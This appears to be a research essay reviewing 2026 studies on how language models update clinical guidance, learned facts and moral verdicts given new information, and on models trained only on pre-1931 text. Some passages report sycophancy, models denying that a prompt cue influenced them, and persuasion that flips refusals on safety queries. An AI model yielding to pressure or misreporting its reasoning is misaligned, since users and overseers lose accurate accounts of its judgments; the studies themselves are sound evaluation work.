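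GPT-5 graded the answers on three points. An answer recognises the revision if it reflects the general direction or meaning of the change. It is clinically correct if it is consistent with the current recommendation. It fully incorporates the revision only if it includes every clinically important part, such as who qualifies, the dose and how strongly the guideline recommends the treatment. Suppose a guideline used to advise a yearly scan for everyone over 50 and now advises one every two years, except for people with a family history of the disease. The answer "every two years for people over 50" recognises that change but doesn't fully incorporate it.

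A cruder measure compares wording:

$$G = \text{F1}(\text{answer}, \text{new}) - \text{F1}(\text{old}, \text{new})$$

F1 measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, so $G$ is positive when the model's answer overlaps more with the new recommendation than the old recommendation does. $G$ was positive for 90.2% of Qwen3-4B's answers, so the updated evidence clearly had an effect.

By GPT-5's grading, Qwen3-4B recognised 90.8% of the revisions and gave a clinically correct answer to 80.2%, but it fully incorporated only 58.5%. It recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1% (30 of 73). The overall differences between the 12 types of revision could be due to chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only difference in full incorporation that remained statistically significant was between replacements and removals, 72.0% of which were fully incorporated.

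### What was wrong with the incomplete answers

Only 5.9% of the model's answers kept outdated content, and 4.5% mixed incompatible parts of the old and new advice. At most 10.4% of all answers therefore had either fault, while 41.5% were incomplete, so at least about three-quarters of the incomplete answers had neither. The common errors were leaving out a detail or an important qualifier, making only part of the change, and getting the strength of the recommendation or the group of patients wrong.

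More than a quarter of the answers about additions were also incomplete, even though additions have no earlier recommendation for the model to retain. Each standard deviation of extra length in a new recommendation roughly halved the odds that the model incorporated it fully. Both findings are consistent with the model dropping parts of new recommendations.

The set-up may have encouraged omissions, because the prompt asked for a direct and concise answer, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3-4B's thinking mode and capped its answers at 256 tokens. Some omissions may instead have occurred because the short passage in the prompt lacked a detail that the grader expected. GPT-5 had checked each new recommendation against the whole guideline rather than the short passage.

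Outdated content appeared in 10.7% of answers about a change in the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% of answers about additions. Of the revision types in ChronoEvo, a change in strength is the closest to a change in how much weight a consideration gets, though it can also reflect better or worse evidence. Such a change may alter only a word or two, which would make it easy to miss.

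The old advice may also have come straight from the prompt. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested seven Gemini models on 630 patient cases that depended on recently revised guidance. Without any guideline in the prompt, the models followed current guidance in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and adding the revised guideline to the prompt raised it by 15.0. Adding the superseded guideline instead lowered every model's score. ChronoEvo's third condition also put the old recommendation in the prompt, so an outdated answer in that condition isn't good evidence that the model was relying on old training data.

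Omissions are common even when nothing has been revised. On a broader set of 3,200 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to fully follow the guideline 7.6% of the time, even with the correct version in its prompt. An automated review attributed just over half of these failures to a missing treatment, test or supportive check. Others came from applying the wrong part of the guideline. For example, one patient had back pain with foot weakness, which called for an immediate MRI scan, but the model usually delayed the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain. When the prompt contained only the relevant section, the failure rate dropped to 3.8%.

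*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a task that involved no revision. The eight models it tested identified 71.1% to 89.6% of the guideline recommendations in a conversation, but followed only 21.8% to 63.2% when they had to give the advice themselves. Some of the gap in ChronoEvo may therefore come from the ordinary difficulty of giving complete medical advice. Testing the models on unchanged recommendations as well would show how much, but ChronoEvo contains only revisions.

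### Larger models, a stronger instruction and a check by clinicians

The table gives results for ten of the 14 models, all in percent except the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 | 30.8 |
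| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 | 34.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8 | 78.0 | 58.2 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 91.9 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 34.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9 | 81.9 | 53.8 | 35.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 20.1 |

Within each family, the larger model mostly did better, but none significantly narrowed the gap between recognising a revision and incorporating it, in the statistical sense. MedGemma's medical specialisation didn't remove the gap either. Zeng and colleagues emphasise that the gap persists, but it is an awkward measure of progress because it shrinks only if incorporation improves faster than recognition. The share of incomplete answers, which was 41.5% for Qwen3-4B and 22.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is more useful to someone relying on the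 advice.

Zeng and colleagues also tried telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the updated evidence over conflicting or outdated advice. Answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, answers that mixed old and new fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which is within the range of chance. This makes sense if most failures are omissions, because telling a model which document takes precedence doesn't help much when it already follows the right one but leaves something out.

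GPT-5 had extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so its grades needed an independent check. Two surgeons reviewed 300 answers without seeing those grades. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it. GPT-5 had graded 57.3% of the same answers as fully incorporating the revision, so its grading was slightly too lenient. The sample included extra replacements and other selected types, so its rates don't describe the whole test. The surgeons considered 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong and the other 83 acceptable advice with something missing.

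### From clinical guidance to moral judgment

Many clinical recommendations contain value judgments, even though they aren't moral views. Tan and colleagues point out that the panels that write guidelines weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms. Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure. It recommends that people with mildly raised blood pressure start medication when their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 7.5%, down from 10%, and it introduced a new risk calculator. A 57-year-old man with a risk of about 8% would have received only lifestyle advice under the old guideline, but his doctor should now offer him medication as well.

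The threshold depends partly on whether preventing some heart attacks is judged to be worth years of daily pills and side effects for everyone above it. A model can apply the new threshold correctly without making that value judgment itself.

The distinction between recognising a revision and incorporating it also applies to moral questions. An answer about the cover letter might cite the latest survey and conclude that applicants needn't mention AI help, but omit the condition that the experience described must be real. A grader who checked only whether the answer mentioned the new facts would miss the error. ChronoEvo's conditions also suit a moral test, since they vary the information the model has while keeping the question the same.

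ChronoEvo's percentages can't be applied to value judgments, because its new guideline is correct by definition and the model is instructed to follow it. A survey of employers doesn't determine the correct verdict on cover letters in that way. The low rate of outdated content isn't reassuring about values either, because a model may drop old medical advice when instructed to and still apply an old moral standard when nobody mentions that the standard has changed.

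### Old and new answers accepted side by side

ChronoEvo measures answers, so it can't show what causes the failures. One possible cause is that learning a new fact doesn't remove the old one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this in *The Future of Facts* on eight open models with invented facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained the models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact, then changed the answer in every sentence, for example by naming a different drug as the cure, and continued training.

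When asked what cures the disease, the models named the new drug and almost never the old one. But when Davidson and colleagues asked whether a particular drug was the cure, the models said yes to both the new drug and the old one. A general habit of agreeing doesn't seem to explain this, because the researchers asked each question as both "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", and the training didn't make the models start accepting the invented drugs as cures for real diseases.

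Davidson and colleagues attribute the result to the training text, which never said that the old answer was wrong. Most real text also leaves this out. For example, a 2026 article about employers who welcome AI-assisted letters is unlikely to add that the advice from 2022 no longer applies.

Adding such statements might not be enough. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe it, much as Slocum and colleagues found with warning notices. Stating the right answer reduces belief in the false claim more, but doesn't eliminate it. With corrections such as "Actually, Noah Lyles won the 100m gold", average belief in six false claims was still 39.9%, according to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026). But the same documents introduced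 and denied the false claim in those experiments, so correcting something a model learned years earlier may work differently.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly Billboard Hot 100 music chart. They asked whether a song had held a particular position in a given week, when it had actually held that position in a nearby week. The models rejected these wrong songs less often than random songs from the top ten, especially when the two weeks were adjacent. This evidence is weaker because each song did hold the position at some point, so the models may have confused the dates. GPT-5.4 made the mistake more often with songs from earlier weeks, as would be expected if old facts persisted after being replaced, but Gemini 3 Flash made it about equally often with songs from earlier and later weeks.

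### Facts that a model can state but not use

Another possible cause is that a model learns a new fact as a sentence without connecting it to anything else it knows. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that Rishi Sunak became the UK's prime minister. It can name the prime minister but not the prime minister's wife. In Slocum and colleagues' terms, the fact has little belief depth.

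Their remedy has three steps. They begin by having Gemini 3 write a short news story about each new fact, for example that Robert Sterling is the new head of McDonald's. The model under training then writes questions that need both the new fact and something it already knows, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" Finally, one copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt, and another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story. Training reduces

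$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

where $c$ is the story, $q$ the question and $r$ the response. The first probability is the teacher's and the second is the student's. The quantity is zero when the two are the same, so the student has to answer as if it had read the story.

Gao and colleagues compared this with other methods on a set of realistic changes, such as new company heads, and a set of counterfactual ones, such as Swedish becoming the official language of Japan. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B correctly answered questions that required reasoning from the new facts when it did not write out its reasoning.

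| Training method | Realistic changes | Counterfactual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted edits (AlphaEdit) | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 23.7% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 88.7% | 36.0% |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 93.8% | 89.0% |

AlphaEdit and ordinary fine-tuning both got at least 96% correct on both sets when the question simply asked for the new fact. But a model can restate a fact without being able to use it, as Ren and colleagues also found. Training on multi-step questions helps, although ordinary fine-tuning was already good enough for most realistic changes. On questions that combined two or three new facts, ordinary fine-tuning got 36.5% correct, compared with 71.9% for the full method. A judgment about the cover letter is more like those questions, since it may depend on several facts at once.

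Scores fell when Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with single-sentence facts, apparently because the teacher treated a bare fact as a temporary instruction. Some of its reasoning included remarks like "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it", and a student trained on such reasoning learns to treat the fact the same way.

Step-by-step reasoning could also undo the training. On counterfactual changes, the score of a student trained only on the teacher's final answers dropped from 89.0% to 43.6% when it reasoned before answering. In one case it recalled the new fact, labelled it fictional and went back to the old one. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well raised the score to 83.0%. With realistic changes, reasoning didn't cause this problem, and it raised the score from 71.9% to 99.0% on questions that combined several new facts. Gao and colleagues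 also mention that their models occasionally applied a new fact where it didn't belong.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, tested a remedy that targets leftover old answers more directly. They asked Qwen3-4B whether current cancer recommendations were correct and, whenever it rejected one, recorded what it would recommend instead. They then trained it on exercises that contrasted its recommendation with the current one. In the most effective format, several similar patients shared one list of possible answers, and the model had to match each patient to the right one. Its accuracy at assigning cancer stages rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, while letting the model without this training look up reference text raised it only to 59.6%. The test measures only whether the model gives the current answer, and Davidson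 and colleagues' models could do that while still confirming the old one.

### The step from facts to framing

None of these experiments tested framing, so any link to outdated framing is an inference. A model that can accept both an old and a new cure for the same disease may also keep both an old and a new description of the same practice, calling AI help with a letter "editing" in one answer and "ghostwriting" in the next. But the claim about the old cure is false, whereas "ghostwriting" may just be a less common description of the same help, so keeping both descriptions isn't necessarily a mistake. It would be a problem if the model used the old description by default without considering the other.

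Using results about training to explain how models respond to prompts is also an inference. Davidson and colleagues changed what the models had learned and didn't test retrieval, whereas ChronoEvo only gave models text in their prompts. Gao and colleagues' method even relies on the teacher reasoning well from a story in its prompt. Poor use of isolated facts is therefore a more likely explanation when a model has been trained on recent news than when it reads a survey pasted into its prompt.

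Their remedy could also preserve an outdated judgment, because the student copies any value judgments in the teacher's answers. A model fine-tuned on an older assistant's replies may do the same.

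## How models' moral judgments respond to new information

Suppose a model judges it dishonest for applicants not to mention that AI helped with a cover letter. A user then pastes in a survey showing that most employers expect such help, and the model changes its judgment to acceptable. The survey may have corrected the model's belief about employers, or it may have led the model to consider something it had left out, such as how much the help benefits applicants. The model may instead have deferred to what other people seem to think, or its answer may have changed only because the prompt was worded differently.

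No published study seems to have given models real facts from after their cutoff and measured how their moral verdicts changed. Yuan and colleagues gave models real news but asked for forecasts, not moral verdicts. Experiments on moral judgment mostly add invented details, arguments or other people's opinions. They show that verdicts change easily, and that many things besides new facts can change them.

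### Wording and chance

Models change some of their verdicts even when nothing relevant has changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how many, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then chose among five verdicts about who was at fault. Each model also judged every original dilemma three times, and its most frequent verdict served as the baseline.

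| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as that everyone supports the narrator | 10.8% |
| The same story in a neutral first-person or third-person style | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| A request for open-ended advice instead of a verdict | 55.0% |

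The last three rows come from a smaller test on 100 unedited dilemmas.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have no more effect than chance, because the models' three verdicts on an identical text failed to agree 8.3% of the time. But three runs fail to agree more often than a single new run differs from the usual verdict. If a model gives an unusual verdict 5% of the time, three runs will disagree in about 14% of cases, while a new run will differ in only 5%. Trivial edits therefore probably have a small effect. Either way, 7.5% is a reasonable noise level for single verdicts. A new fact that changes 7 or 8 verdicts in 100 may have no more effect than a trivial edit, such as adding a remark about the weather.

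The noise is much higher for some dilemmas than for others. Across all the rewrites, a model's verdict changed 8.9% of the time when it had blamed only the other person and 50.6% of the time when it had blamed everyone. Verdicts on a question that divides people, like the one about the cover letter, may well change at a rate closer to 50.6%.

The chatbot itself can also change between two questions. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to rate the long-term effect on the country of 40 real actions by US presidents, on a scale from −5 to +5. These are judgments about consequences more than about right and wrong, and Vasilyev supplied no new facts. The scores were fairly stable, and two different chatbots gave the same action opposite signs only 4.3% of the time. But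 on five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting gave a score of zero to 14.3% of the actions, compared with 2.5% on the other days before September 22. The rate returned to normal on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev found no documented cause.

On six days in the same month, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a knowledge cutoff of August 2026 instead of January. It rated a set of hypothetical reforms as less beneficial on those days, but its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed. The stable scores don't show that seven months of extra knowledge made no difference to its view of those actions. Models often report their own cutoffs wrongly, so it may not have had that knowledge. The latest action on the list also dates from January 2026, so any newer knowledge could only have concerned the actions' later effects.

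### Social pressure

A survey of employers reports facts, but it also tells the model what many people think. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested what opinion does on its own. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reason. The questions had two options each and came from factual benchmarks and from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Their measure is

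$$A = \frac{\text{BCR}}{\text{HCR}}$$

where BCR is how often a model corrects a wrong answer when the opinion points to the right one, and HCR is how often it abandons a right answer when the opinion points to the wrong one. A value above 1 means that the model follows good advice more readily than bad. The average was 1.58 for factual questions but 1.04 for moral ones, and Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful.

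The moral result is weaker than it looks because, before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral benchmark 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, which opinions count as helpful is arbitrary, and the two rates will tend to be equal. The experiment does show that an opinion without a reason can reverse a moral answer. Strongly worded opinions reversed about 37% of the moral answers on average, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits in the Reddit dilemmas. The rate ranged from roughly 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to more than 60% for GPT-4o-mini.

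Pressure can also move a model's judgments in the wrong direction. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested how models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, choose which of two groups of people to save. It compared each model's choices without a cue to its choices after a short cue favouring one group or the other. Across this task and two existing benchmarks, the cues shifted how often models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the unaltered prompts shifted it by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. This noise is lower than the 7.5% for single verdicts partly because opposite changes cancel out in an average.

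In the group-saving task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects moved choices in the opposite direction from the cue. The cues that backfired most often were a claim that people in a recent survey preferred saving one group and a vaguer claim to have heard something similar. Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the cases where a cue had backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Asking a model is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether the employer survey changed its answer.

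### Separating evidence from pressure

Sycophancy is going along with a user's view regardless of its merits. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning because a user's opinion can itself be evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates pressure messages, which only express disagreement, from evidence messages, which add relevant information. As its title suggests, making a model less likely to yield to pressure can also make it worse at using evidence.

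*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that the internal components that support deferring to a user also help a model revise its answers in response to other sources. The paper studied factual claims. If moral questions work the same way, training a model to hold its position when users disagree may also make it give too little weight to a survey pasted into the conversation.

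Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They tested several models on three tasks, including judging whether an action in a short story was moral. GPT-5 models wrote the extra evidence for that task, such as a circumstance that would make the action more acceptable. Each model estimated a probability after seeing the evidence alone, again when the prompt added that a named person believed a particular outcome, and again when the user claimed to believe it. If the estimate moved more for the user's belief than for the named person's, they counted the difference as sycophancy.

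Pooled over the three tasks, the extra movement was equivalent to an estimate rising from 50% to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to about 76% for Llama 3.2 1B.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the evidence moved the estimates by the right amount. A model gave its initial probability for a judgment $X$, and estimated how likely the evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true and if it were false. By Bayes' rule, its new probability should be

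$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that an action is wrong. It then learns of a circumstance that it had considered 20% likely if the action is wrong and 60% likely if it isn't. Its estimate should drop to 33%. When the prompt included nobody's opinion, the models' typical error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models therefore made considerable errors in using evidence even without social pressure.

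This standard tests only whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other. A model with an outdated value could meet it perfectly if the value influenced all its estimates in the same way.

### Reminders of a consideration

Added text can also change a verdict by drawing attention to something the model already had reason to consider. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for some benefit. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma. One stated the good consequences of breaking the rule, such as preventing more deaths. Another described the victims' suffering vividly. A third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

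For a scenario $x$ and its variation $v(x)$, the shift is

$$\text{CPS}(x) = p(a^* \mid v(x)) - p(a^* \mid x)$$

where $p(a^*)$ is the probability that the model chooses to break the rule. A model that would kill the leader 20% of the time in the original and 30% of the time in the variation has a shift of 0.10.

Nearly all 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and close relationships. The 132 people who answered a smaller version of the survey responded most to relationships (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3).

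Random wording effects are unlikely to explain these shifts. Each model answered every version 60 times, across three phrasings of the question and both orders of the options. Most of the shifts are well above the 1.1 to 2.5 points that Blandfort and colleagues saw when they repeated a prompt. But all three variations favour breaking the rule, so some of the movement may be a response to any added text that leans one way. Testing variations that strengthen the case for keeping the rule would help to check this.

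New facts explain only some of the changes in models' choices. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the main outcomes the same, so the version about consequences mostly made explicit what a careful reader could have inferred. If a model changes its choice after reading that version, its earlier choice probably didn't take enough account of those consequences, as with the judge who condemns the cover letter without considering the benefit of the help. Replacing strangers with family, however, does change a fact about the case.

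When given new information, models that usually kept to the rule in the original dilemmas shifted their verdicts about as much as those that often broke it. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more.

In all of these variations, the prompt names the consideration for the model. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that almost all of them do the same. By the survey's assessment, only one paper gave models raw information from which they had to pick out the morally relevant features themselves. A third of the papers examined how models weigh such features, but some did so only indirectly, by varying the scenario. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

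A model might weigh an applicant's difficulty with written English sensibly when the prompt mentions it, but never raise it unprompted. Most of the tests in the survey would miss that weakness because they list the considerations for the model, which real users asking about a cover letter don't usually do. Snoswell and colleagues also found no paper that checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict.

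### Information compared with appeals to values

If models' moral judgments changed mostly in response to facts, persuasion with facts should work better than persuasion with values. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. One model spent up to ten rounds trying to change another's position, using relevant information in some conversations and appeals to values in others. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that one model had answered and another had refused.

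The table shows how often the persuaded model switched sides and how far it moved from its first position on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Switched: information | Switched: values | Moved: information | Moved: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 60.8% | 29.4 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 22.8% | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 22.8% | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 | 21.5 |

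Information made three of the four models switch their judgments more often than appeals to values did, but appeals to values moved three of the four further along the scale. Only Claude Sonnet 4 responded more to information on both measures, while DeepSeek V3.1 responded more to appeals to values on both. The kind of persuasion seems to have mattered less than which model was being persuaded.

Even the high switch rates need careful interpretation, because the persuading model supplied the information itself, and it may not have been accurate or new to the other model. The results also combine the two kinds of question, and a switch on a safety query may only mean that the model agreed to a request it had refused. For Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b, the rates in the table are close to the 27.3% of verdicts that changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold a dilemma in the third person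 without adding information. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, but it shows that a switch alone is weak evidence that new information changed a model's moral judgment.

Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts and then answer survey questions about issues such as gun control. To test whether information about an issue caused the changes in answers, they hid the 200 sentences closest in meaning to it. Across three conservative works and ten selected issues, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, both with the full text and with those sentences hidden. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from about 17% to 7% when the sentences were hidden, a difference of only three answers out of 30.

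Grok 4's result suggests that the general outlook of a text can change a model's stance even when the passages directly about the issue are hidden, though hiding sentences by their similarity to the issue may leave some relevant facts visible. A long article about how employers now welcome AI might make a model more lenient about cover letters even if its figures were removed. A changed verdict therefore doesn't prove that the new fact caused the change.

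### Verdicts that don't move

An unchanged verdict is just as hard to interpret. The model may weigh some consideration differently, leave one out, or accept a fact that isn't enough to change its verdict. Wang and Koch (2026) add in *Beyond Sycophancy* that the position the prompt argues for may be too far from the model's own.

In one study, eight models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then answered each dilemma again after being given their earlier answer and an argument for a position one to six points away. If a model at 6 is given an argument for 4 and moves to 5.2, it has closed 40% of the gap. The models typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the argument was for a position within two points of their own, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. In 157 trials at those longer distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the exact position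 the argument supported, although its answers moved toward it.

Weaker arguments for distant positions don't seem to explain the pattern. Another model rated the arguments without knowing the distance, and adjusting for these ratings and for features such as length changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception to the pattern, moving most readily towards positions four points away.

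A model that considers it clearly dishonest not to mention AI help with a cover letter might therefore barely respond to an argument that the omission is perfectly fine, yet move noticeably after an argument that it is a minor fault. Someone who tried only the first argument could easily mistake the weak response for a firmly held outdated value. The effect may be smaller when someone supplies only facts, such as a statistic, because facts don't argue for a position in the same way.

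Wang and Koch describe the pattern as specific to moral questions because it didn't appear when they repeated the test with factual ones. But that test used only four models and 17 factual questions, all of which the models already tended to answer correctly. There is no good reason for a model to shift away from a correct answer at any distance. The contrast may be between settled and open questions rather than between factual and moral ones, and a test with disputed factual questions could help distinguish the two explanations.

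A model's earlier answer can also keep it from changing its verdict. In another experiment, Wang and Koch inserted a position that the model hadn't preferred into the prompt and attributed it to different sources. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when it was presented as the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The effect was much weaker in newer models, and GPT-5.4 adopted its supposed earlier answer only 12% of the time. But models that adopted such a position often kept it after reading an argument for their original view, in 26% of cases for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

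Disagreement can make a model more confident in its answer. Wang and Koch had a model reconsider its answer after reading arguments from three other copies of itself. GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer rose by 27 percentage points when two of the three disagreed with it, and by 13 points when all three agreed.

If someone asks about the cover letter, pastes in the survey and asks again in the same conversation, the model's first verdict is still in the prompt, and the model may simply repeat it. Asking the second question in a new conversation, with the survey included, would prevent this. Even then, an unchanged verdict wouldn't prove that the model's values are outdated, because the model might not be taking full account of the survey.

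## What models trained only on old text show

Missing facts and outdated values are hard to separate in current assistants because their training text is mostly recent and mixes many periods. The distinction is clearer in historical models. A model trained only on text from before 1931 lacks almost a century of news, and until post-training, its values can come only from that text.

### talkie and TypewriterLM

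Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest historical model they know of. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works up to that date.

All of this text had to come from scanned paper. Conventional scanning software makes so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises that to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

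TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly all of the text comes from books in Harvard's library.

Both teams checked the cutoff by measuring how surprising the model finds descriptions of later events. The measure is bits per byte, which, like perplexity, is low when the model finds the text predictable:

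$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_{i}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

The top of the fraction adds up how improbable each token is under the model, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the total to bits. In English, a byte is roughly one character, so a 100-character description that takes 90 bits scores 0.9, and one that takes 140 bits scores 1.4. Each extra bit halves the probability the model assigns to the text. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

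Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times by how surprising they were to talkie. The average score rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. The historical models' scores rose around their cutoffs, while those of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed about level.

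These scores are evidence about knowledge and language, not values. A description of a 1965 event may be surprising partly because it contains words that didn't exist in 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measured this effect in models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. For the largest model, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on vocabulary from after 1918 than on vocabulary from the period, a gap that modern Polish models didn't show.

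There is less evidence about these models' values. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. Liu (2026) reports in *Lüshi-1840* that a Classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, many of them offensive today. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that models like their own Ranke-4B reproduce a period's moral judgments more reliably than prompted modern models do. This is to be expected if models pick up values from pretraining text, but none of these sources gives figures for how often the old views appear.

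### Later facts in old models

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie answered Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but some later material got through. They list modern documents with the wrong date and old books with modern introductions or footnotes as likely sources.

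These leaks seem to be small. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about events from before and after their cutoffs, and had a Gemini model judge whether each answer contained correct information beyond what was in the question. The post-trained version of talkie gave such information for 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones. One version of TypewriterLM did so for 20.3% and 0.6%. TypewriterLM's 0.6% is weaker evidence that little leaked, because a model that can recall only a fifth of the events it was supposed to learn would also fail to recall most of the leaked ones.

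talkie can also have a later fact without using it. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model doubts that there will be a second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. A few leaked details about the war evidently don't change its general picture of the future.

Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have entered TypewriterLM unnoticed, because finding them would require getting particular answers from the model and judging each one. They traced two of its leaked facts, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications that the library had catalogued under the year of their first volume. A volume that discusses the Civil Rights Act probably also contains later attitudes to race.

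Modern values could enter the training text without any modern facts. Kocur's Polish training text turned out to include 79 translations recent enough to be in copyright. A modern translator of an old novel may have softened a slur or chosen a kinder word for a servant, and a test of historical knowledge would miss this because the translation mentions no modern events.

### How old is a 1930 model?

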